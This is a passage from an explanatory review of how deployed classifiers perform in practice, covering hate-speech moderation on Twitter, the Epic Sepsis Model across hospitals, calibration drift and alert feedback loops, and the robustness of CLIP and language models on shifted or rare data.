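Some of the misses may instead come from disagreement about what counts as hate. In an April 2026 follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day under Twitter's own policy, which does not protect political groups. By that definition, average prevalence across the eight languages was only 0.29%. The best classifier's average precision, averaged over the languages, was about 15%, down from 18% in HateDay. It would normally fall further when positives become less than half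 as common, so attacks on political groups were probably among the harder cases.

Results from Nigeria show that a classifier's score can depend heavily on how hate is defined. In HateDay, a classifier built for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. HateDay's labelling guidelines partly reused the definition behind that classifier's training data. The follow-up used a new definition, and no classifier scored above 5% on Nigerian tweets, though that result rests on only 51 hateful tweets. Hate was rarer under the new definition, but not by enough to explain such a large drop. The most likely explanation is that the classifier had learned annotation conventions that differed from those in the follow-up.

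Differences between languages are harder to interpret. The best classifier averaged 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But its score in English was 10.1%, about the same as in Arabic and slightly lower than in Indonesian, so the gap comes mainly from higher scores in French, Spanish and German. Perspective doesn't officially support Turkish, and hate made up only 0.3% of the Indonesian sample, which by itself lowers average precision. Users of these three languages do get worse protection from public classifiers, but three languages are too few to show that the cause is a general neglect of non-European ones.

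### Language models that receive only a prompt

For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues asked two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, to classify each tweet as "hateful" or "non-hateful". Both averaged 4.2% across the eight languages, compared with 8.8% for the best open classifiers and 17.9% for Perspective. They did better than the open classifiers in a few cases. On Indian tweets, for example, Llama scored 13.4% and the best open classifier scored 7.8%, though Perspective scored 42.9%.

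The test put the language models at a disadvantage. Average precision rewards a fine-grained ranking, which trained classifiers provide because they give each tweet a continuous score. A language model's score for a tweet was the share of "hateful" answers across three runs of the prompt, so it could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The prompt also didn't define hate. The results are good evidence against using a small model in this way, but weak evidence about larger models with better instructions.

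The follow-up tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with a prompt that defined hate speech, listed its common forms and excluded posts that were merely offensive or political. GPT-5.1 still had very low precision when its recall was high. Tonneau and colleagues plot its precision and recall but don't state the numbers.

At a prevalence of 0.29%, even a model that catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 1% of the others has a precision of 21%. The prompt may also have caused some of GPT-5.1's false alarms. The prompt's definition of hate included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators' definition required incitement to violence or a direct attack.

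Language models also flag too much when harmful text is common. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), 10–40% of the test sentences were harmful, but the models often labelled 60–70% of all the sentences as harmful. Recall was often above 85% and precision often below 30%.

GPT-5.1 output only 0 or 1, so the follow-up can't show whether the model would rank tweets better than Perspective does. This matters because a ranking can be useful to a platform even when no single threshold works.

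### One platform, one day and public models

Random samples give the best estimate of how well a classifier would work in use, but only for the source of the sample. Both studies cover the text of tweets from one day in 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Some estimates are imprecise even for that day. For example, Perspective's average precision for Kenya is 9.1%, give or take 6.1 points.

The labels are also less certain than the high agreement between annotators suggests. The follow-up reports that only 103 of 423 hateful tweets received a hateful vote from all three annotators, while 169 received just one. The first author checked every tweet with at least one such vote, so the final labels for this rare class depend heavily on one person's reading of the policy. No classifier could match these labels perfectly, and some apparent errors would be reasonable disagreements.

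*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) provides a little evidence from another platform, Bluesky. It describes a search for hate speech among the 2,000 most reposted English posts between January and April 2026. GPT-4o-mini screened the posts, and GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the ones it flagged. On 133 posts that people had labelled, GPT-4o was right 97.7% of the time, the same as a program that never flags anything. GPT-4o found one of the three hateful posts and raised one false alarm. Three hateful posts are far too few to estimate recall, and viral posts are not a random sample.

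Platforms may have better classifiers than the public ones because they can use a person's earlier posts, the rest of the conversation and reports from other users. The share of hateful tweets that later disappeared gives some indirect evidence about Twitter's system. Tonneau and colleagues found that about 20% were gone five months later because the tweet had been deleted or the account suspended. This includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, accounted for 8.6%.

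After adjusting for differences between accounts and tweets, hateful tweets were not significantly more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content was 17 points more likely, so Twitter could clearly remove some kinds of material in large amounts. The data aren't enough to tell whether Twitter failed to detect the hateful tweets or detected them and chose not to act.

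### Ranking posts for human moderators

A platform can send the highest-scoring posts to human moderators instead of removing them automatically. In the follow-up, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best classifier scored highest. At a prevalence of 0.29%, fewer than one in twenty tweets in that group would be hateful. That is far too few for automatic removal, but moderators would find hateful tweets about 16 times as often as they would by reading tweets at random.

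In HateDay, moderators would still have to review at least 10% of all tweets (5.1 million a day in English alone) to catch more than 80% of the hateful tweets. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20–40% of them in most languages and countries.

The follow-up tries to make the task manageable by considering how many people react to a tweet. Two thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all such reactions to hate. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated moderators who review tweets in order of

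$$\text{hatefulness score} \times \log(1 + \text{reactions in the first ten minutes})$$

If each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators review each tweet, 1,000 moderators can review about 267,000 tweets a day, or 0.5% of those in English.

In the simulation, the moderators Twitter reported having in 2023 would prevent an average of 24.5% of reactions to hateful tweets across six languages. They would prevent a meaningful share in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% across all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or roughly $400 million a year. Catching 80% of all hateful tweets, popular or not, would cost 16.6% of revenue. For comparison, the largest possible fines are 6% of global revenue under the EU's Digital Services Act and 10% under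 the UK's Online Safety Act.

These costs depend heavily on the assumptions. With one moderator per tweet instead of three, the 7.9% falls to 2.6%. An earlier version of the paper, which used different wages and combined hatefulness with reactions differently, put the two costs at 2.9% and 60.6% of revenue. The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, although the trained annotators often disagreed about which tweets were hateful.

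A more basic problem is that the simulation uses reactions from the first ten minutes both to choose which tweets to review and to count how much exposure the review prevents. A real platform can't prevent reactions that it has to observe first. The result is a good guide only if the tweets that attract early reactions also attract most of the later ones, and if moderators review those tweets quickly.

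The cost varies greatly between languages. Preventing 80% of reactions to hate would cost 1.3% of revenue for English and about $21 million for German. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the total, despite lower wages, because the classifiers rank hate so poorly in those languages that moderators must read far more harmless tweets to find it.

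## Follow-up of systems in use

Tonneau and colleagues needed annotators to identify hateful tweets, but hospital records eventually show which patients fell ill. Researchers can therefore follow a medical classifier for months after staff start using it. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the electronic health records company Epic Systems supplies to hundreds of US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

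### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). Recall was 33% and precision was 12%, which imply an alert in about 19% of stays.

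Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about the labels. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients.

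Version 1 also had something close to a shortcut, because its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the score partly repeats the doctor's own judgement. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this input among the likely reasons for version 1's poor results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when only predictions made before treatment counted.

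Alerts can also come too late to help. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues evaluated version 1 of the Epic sepsis model on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, recall was 14.7% and precision 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any time during the stay, recall was 41.5% and precision 31.4%. But in half of the stays with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, so the higher figures include these late alerts as successes.

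Results for version 1 also varied between hospitals. Research on more than 800,000 patient encounters, described by Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 followed in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

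The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, starting when each switched to version 2. All four had tuned the model on their own records, and staff received its alerts. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one where the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Prevalence of sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
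|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three test sites. This time the claim held up. Only Michigan fell below that range, by 0.01. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every site. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at those sites, and a precision of 7–14% at the same recall.

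The thresholds varied between hospitals far more than the model's ability to rank patients did. Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. A score of 37 doesn't mean a 37% risk, and tuning the model at each site did not make scores comparable between sites. A hospital therefore can't copy another hospital's threshold, even if the model ranks patients well at both.

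MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. By the precision formula, about half of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had sepsis if its prevalence had matched Oregon's and its error rates had stayed the same.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the ranking varied. One is that the model probably recognises sepsis more easily when it begins outside the hospital. The emergency department was where 72% of cases began at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, compared with 39% in Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Length of stay may also matter. The researchers judged each encounter by whether any score reached the threshold, and the median patient had 93 scores in Michigan but 11 at MetroHealth, so a Michigan patient without sepsis had many more chances of a false alarm. The number of scores can't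 fully explain the variation, because Michigan also had the lowest AUROC when the researchers evaluated every score separately.

### What counts as sepsis, and what counts as a prediction

No single test settles a diagnosis of sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to the medical record. Dutta and colleagues compared three sets of rules on the same 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They had trained version 2 locally and ran it silently, so staff never saw its scores.

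| Definition | Main use | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model scores best under SEP-1 by AUROC and best under Sepsis-3 by average precision. The two measures disagree because SEP-1 identifies fewer than half as many patients with sepsis as Sepsis-3 does. The model's average precision is about 13 times that of a random ranking under SEP-1, 8 times under Sepsis-3 and 6 times under Adult Sepsis Event. The three definitions were designed for different purposes and no single one is correct, so the results give a range of plausible scores for the same predictions.

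The choice of patients matters as much as the definition of sepsis. In about 68% of the encounters, the patient visited the emergency department and then went home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. AUROC depends on how easy the negative cases are, and much of the 0.89 comes from distinguishing patients who will soon go home from those who are seriously ill, which doctors can do without help. Zech and colleagues found a similar effect when they pooled X-rays from two hospitals.

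In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect from the unit of analysis. They ran version 2 silently, without local tuning, for 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. In one analysis, they counted each stay once, using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient didn't develop sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, and a precision of 14.5% at a threshold of 25.

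In the other analysis, they counted every hour, starting two hours after admission. For each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Averaged over all hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and precision was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

The analysis by stay overstates the score's accuracy. It relies on knowing when sepsis will begin, which nurses can't know, and it ignores false alarms earlier in the stays of patients who develop sepsis. But an AUROC of 0.62 is unusually low. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 when they evaluated individual scores over the same eight-hour period. Local training may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, which probably lowered it. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival, when scores were also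 highest, and comparing scores only with others from the same hour leaves this pattern out of the AUROC.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for a few hours to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after every alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that the pause after an early false alarm can block a later, useful alert. The figure is probably too low, because a nurse who saw the first alert may already be watching the patient closely.

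Which analysis is more useful depends on what staff do with an alert. At the four health systems, staff would have to respond to between 4 and 8 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis at some point in the stay, which may be acceptable for adding patients to a watch list. They would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one who would develop it within 12 hours, which is a lot if a doctor is supposed to go to the bedside each time.

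### Four clinical systems over two years

A hospital also needs to know whether a classifier that works at launch will still work a year later. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. System A predicts which patients will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C uses laboratory results to support diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MR scans to predict harm within 30 days.

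Kopanitsa compared the tests before launch with the first six months of use and with the period after that. To measure calibration, researchers commonly fit a line between the predicted probability $s$ and the true probability $p$ of the outcome:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With perfect calibration, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme.

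| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before launch | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the later period, System A had a calibration slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both come from the same fitted calibration line, about 65% of the patients it gave an 80% risk needed intensive care, as did about 8% of those it gave a 5% risk. A ward that acts on these probabilities would treat some patients too urgently and others not urgently enough, even though the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78.

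Kopanitsa concludes that calibration drifts before ranking does. Systems A and B provide good evidence for this, since their AUROC hardly changed in the first six months but their calibration changed by more than chance would explain. The change in System C's calibration was smaller and less certain. System D doesn't fit the pattern, because its AUROC dropped by 0.03 in the first six months and eventually fell further than any other system's.

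A hospital that checks only AUROC may therefore miss the problem for months. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in weekly AUROC or average precision over five and a half months of version 2, but they didn't report weekly calibration. Their findings are consistent with Kopanitsa's results for the same stage.

Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs that don't require knowing patients' outcomes. Over time, more inputs were missing or late when the systems made predictions. For Systems A and B, these were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished nursing notes. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The fall was 0.38 for System B, 0.24 for System C and 0.21 for System D. Changes in patient demographics were not clearly associated with calibration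 in any system.

This is useful evidence that a classifier can deteriorate because of how a hospital records its data, even if the patients stay much the same. It doesn't prove that missing inputs caused the deterioration, because both got worse over the same months and another change, such as a new way of documenting care, could have caused both. Kopanitsa adjusted for time and tested whether missing inputs predicted later calibration, but reports only that they changed before calibration or alongside it. A sign that appears alongside the problem doesn't give warning before it starts, but a hospital can still see the sign sooner because it needn't wait for outcomes. Kopanitsa didn't test how often an alarm based on these signs would be false.

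The effects may also be larger or smaller at other hospitals. The study has a single author, doesn't name the systems or their vendors, and covers one organisation, so others can't easily check it. It also excluded any system whose developers retrained it or changed its threshold during the study. Excluding these systems makes the drift easier to interpret, but hospitals that maintain their systems may see less of it.

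*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022) covers a much wider range of data. The researchers trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, finance, transport and weather, then tested them on later data. Performance degraded over time in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. The share of systems in use that deteriorate may differ, because the researchers chose the datasets and trained the models for the experiment, and nobody maintained the models as an owner might. Pairs that share a dataset also aren't independent, and a count of pairs doesn't show how many of the losses were large enough to matter.

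### Outcomes that arrive late

To measure recall, precision or calibration, a hospital has to know what happened to each patient. In Kopanitsa's study, finding out took 1 to 3 days for System A, 3 to 14 days for System B, 1 to 4 weeks for System D and 2 to 8 weeks for System C. If System C began to fail on 1 January, the clinic wouldn't have a complete set of results for January until almost the end of March, and it would keep using the predictions in the meantime.

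Checking the first results to arrive is faster but can be misleading. Doctors probably confirm obvious diagnoses sooner than difficult ones, so the early results would contain too many easy cases and make the classifier look better than it is. Calculating a hospital's scores over shorter periods doesn't remove the delay either, and leaves fewer cases for each score. This is why signs that don't require confirmed diagnoses, such as missing inputs, are attractive, and why researchers have developed statistical alarms for changes in the data.

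### Alerts that change the outcome

Unlike a rain forecast, a sepsis alert is supposed to affect the outcome it predicts. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call a model a victim of its own success when doctors respond to its alert and prevent the outcome, which makes the prediction look wrong.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients who each have a 40% risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Without treatment, 400 of them would develop it, so the model's precision would be 40%. If staff treat all of them and treatment prevents half of the cases, only 200 develop shock, and the measured precision is 20%. More generally, if precision without treatment is $P$, staff treat a share $u$ of the flagged patients and treatment prevents a share $e$ of the cases among them, the hospital will measure

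$$P_{measured} = P\,(1 - ue)$$

If everyone ignores a model's alerts, its precision stays at 40%. A monitoring team that sees only the outcomes could therefore keep that model and switch off one whose alerts help people prevent the events it predicts.

Retraining on these outcomes can make things worse. The new records show that patients with the warning signs usually recovered, but not that the alert was the reason. A model trained on these records would give such patients lower scores, and doctors would no longer get the warning that led to treatment. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

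A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, it gives similar patients a 0% chance. Each prediction looks accurate, even if ECMO would have saved some of the patients.

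Sepsis adds a further complication because the label depends on what doctors do. The Sepsis-3 rules count a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order them can turn a false alarm into a recorded case of sepsis, which raises measured precision. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treats never counts as a missed case. Wong and colleagues recognise that this could have inflated their results. They found that the rate of recorded sepsis stayed about the same after each site introduced version 2. However, all four sites already used version 1 alerts, so the comparison can't show how either version's alerts affect the labels.

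Silent runs avoid these problems because staff can't respond to scores they don't see. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the silent runs by Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues gave per-stay AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86. Both are within the 0.82 to 0.92 range from the four sites with live alerts, so there is no sign that live alerts greatly changed version 2's measured ability to rank patients by risk. The hospitals differ too much to rule out a smaller effect.

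Altered outcomes could also explain some of the drift that Kopanitsa measured. Calibration fell most in Systems A and B, whose predictions prompted staff to act, and effective treatment would make high predictions look too high. However, the share of System A's patients who needed intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which makes a large effect from prevention less likely. Such an effect is still possible, because alerts can prevent some transfers to intensive care while prompting doctors to order others. Kopanitsa discusses such feedback but didn't model it.

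Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Time for Pathology AI* that a silent run can't show whether alerts help patients. To test this, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or wards to use the model or not, then compare how their patients fare. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. Developers can also build models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. Without a randomised trial, these models depend on the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

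There is little evidence that the Epic model itself saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis by billing codes. If the alerts led doctors to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the same number of people died.

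### Patients without a usable prediction

Accuracy figures usually cover only the cases in which a system gives an answer, so they can leave out problems that arise in use. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on visits to 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' retinas and a Google system checked the photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes. As a sensible precaution, the system rejected photographs that were too poor to grade reliably. But nurses often worked in rooms with unsuitable lighting, and the system rejected about a fifth of their photographs in the first six months. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and some patients faced a trip to a specialist because the system couldn't read their photographs.

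None of this would lower the system's accuracy on the photographs it accepted. The researchers were studying how the clinics worked rather than checking every diagnosis, so their visits don't provide an error rate. The visits show that a hospital should count rejected cases and waiting times as well as errors. Rejections and waiting times are available immediately, and Kopanitsa lists image quality and delays among the signs that a screening programme can monitor before specialists confirm the diagnoses.

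The sepsis results have a similar gap. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan, and the 60% recall in Michigan applies only to the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients on arrival, since they were already ill, but the model gave no usable warning for them.

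## Language and image-text models tested on shifted data

Most classifiers in the earlier sections learned from one labelled collection, so their training data did not cover a new hospital or social network. Many image-text and language models have learned from a large part of the public internet. This could make them less sensitive to changes in the data, or it could just mean that fewer inputs are new to them. In the second case, they will still fail on data that is rare on the internet, which includes much niche data.

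### CLIP and its training data

OpenAI trained CLIP, an image-text model, on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Its two networks, one for images and one for text, turn their inputs into lists of numbers. Training makes an image's list similar to its own caption's list and different from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, users write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the class whose list is most similar to the photograph's.

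*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared zero-shot CLIP with an ImageNet-trained network that had the same accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Test images | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and settings) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
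| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP's accuracy is 76.2% on the old ImageNet test set, and the formula predicts that a model with that score will get 64.4% on the new one. CLIP's actual accuracy on the new set is almost 6 points higher than predicted. This difference, called effective robustness, is only 1 to 2 points for the best earlier models.

CLIP recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy test where even logistic regression on the raw pixels does better. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like these digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the fragility of neural networks and mostly avoids the problem by training on such varied data that nearly every test is in-distribution.

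In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the variety of its training images. CLIP also differs from ordinary classifiers in that it learns from sentences, so the researchers tested whether this made it more robust. They recovered the original Flickr text for over 400,000 ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP-style models on the photographs and text. These models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The size of the training set, the use of text prompts at test time and the training objective also had little effect.

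Varied training data may contain near copies of the test images, but these can't be the main explanation for CLIP's accuracy on shifted data. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) took LAION, a public collection of captioned images, and deleted every image that was more similar to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image was. CLIP models trained on the rest did worse on some tests, but their overall accuracy stayed high.

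This filter still left many drawings in the data that did not closely resemble a test image. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained CLIP only on natural photographs, and it lost much of its accuracy on drawings and paintings. The two results are consistent if CLIP needs to have seen drawings but not the particular drawings in the test. CLIP has then learned more than the individual images in its pretraining data, since it can recognise a new sketch of a cat. But kinds of images missing from that data, such as a new type of medical scan, may be as difficult for CLIP as for an ordinary network.

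### Rare concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much the amount of exposure matters in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts from common tests and counted how often each appeared in five public pretraining sets, requiring that it be both in the caption and in the image. Models' accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency $f$:

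$$accuracy \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of points. Suppose $b$ is 10 points, a common animal appears in a million images, and models recognise it 75% of the time. Models would recognise an animal that appears in 100 images about 35% of the time, and would need 10,000 times as many images of it to reach 75%.

Enlarging the pretraining set is an inefficient way to close this gap. If developers collect ten times as much data with the same mix of concepts, accuracy rises by 10 points on both animals and the 40-point gap remains. The gap narrows only when accuracy on the common animal approaches its maximum. Collecting images of the rare animal is far more efficient, but someone has to know in advance that the animal will matter.

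The relationship between a concept's frequency in the pretraining data and model performance is a correlation, and rare concepts may also be harder to recognise or have more obscure names. Udandarao and colleagues found that the correlation persisted when they controlled for similarity between pretraining and test images. They also built a test set of 290 concepts that are rare in the pretraining data, and models did much worse on it than on ImageNet. These results are good evidence that frequency matters, but how much performance improves with frequency on a particular medical or moderation task is unknown.

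Newer chat models that accept images answer in words. For example, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) had GPT-4o mini and similar models classify camera-trap photographs by giving them a list of labels and asking for one name. Although such models have learned from much more text than CLIP, *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) found that models like GPT-4V did worse than CLIP on standard image classification, and that their accuracy on a class was strongly correlated with how often it appeared in their training data. The models often contained the information needed to classify the images but had not learned to turn it into the right name.

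Image-text models can fail almost completely on rare categories. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 datasets of objects and image types that are uncommon on the internet, and tests whether models can find each object and draw a box around it. Qwen2.5-VL, a chat model, and GroundingDINO, a specialised detector, scored below 2% zero-shot on the difficult medical datasets. Drawing an accurate box is harder than naming what is in the picture, so this doesn't mean that the models would misclassify 98% of such images. Newer models may also do better. Still, a model that can find cars and pedestrians without any labelled examples may not be able to find a lesion without them.

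### When the training data are unknown

Researchers could count concepts in LAION because it is public. But outsiders can only guess whether a dataset is out-of-distribution for a closed model such as GPT-4, so a good score might mean that the model handles unfamiliar data well or that it was trained on similar data.

This uncertainty affects BOSS, a collection of 20 text datasets that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. It covers five tasks, including toxic-comment detection. For each task, they trained models on one dataset and tested them on new examples from it and on three other datasets. Smaller models fine-tuned on the first dataset clearly beat language models on the new examples. On the other three datasets, language models with a few examples in the prompt tended to do better.

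Two features of the test datasets make the second result somewhat less convincing. The researchers chose the datasets partly because fine-tuned models did badly on them, which favors the language models. The datasets were also public, so the language models may have seen them in training. The first result is harder to discount, since prior exposure would have helped the language models there too.

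Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri found a similar pattern in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested models that grade other models' answers from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned versions of Llama, an open model family, on 100,000 graded answers. On data similar to the training data, the models' correlation with the reference grades in Spanish averaged 0.79 after training on English, Spanish and Basque together, up from 0.47 zero-shot. In Basque, it rose from 0.57 to 0.77.

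Zubiaga and colleagues then used FLASK, a dataset with a different origin. Fine-tuning still helped small models, but they did worse than large models that had not been fine-tuned. It could also make the large models worse. However, people had graded the answers in FLASK, while a language model had generated the test data that resembled the training data, writing answers to match particular grades. The results may therefore reflect a change in grading standards as well as in the answers. A model fine-tuned on one set of annotation conventions will still apply them to data annotated differently.

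### Examples in the prompt

Labelled examples in a prompt act as a small training set that the user can inspect. Researchers can therefore create a known shift by taking the examples from one source and the test texts from another, even if the model's original training data are secret.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the example texts in the prompt with random sentences from an unrelated collection, while keeping the set of labels and the format. Performance fell by 3 to 16 percentage points in three of four model set-ups. One of them did worse on multiple-choice questions with the random examples than with no examples. The paper suggests that examples help partly because they resemble the text the model is about to classify.

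More realistic changes also reduce accuracy. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2025) found that GPT-4 and similar models identified a text's genre much less accurately when the examples they were given were about one topic, such as travel, and the test texts were about another, such as history. The same happened when the models had to recognise machine-written text.

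A likely reason is that the prompt contains a shortcut. If a prompt's only two examples of a review praise a hotel and a beach, the model can't tell from them whether a review is a text that gives an opinion or a text about holidays. Roussinov and colleagues therefore told the model to use clues from style and ignore those from topic. This narrowed the gap by up to 20 points, while asking the model to reason step by step was not enough.

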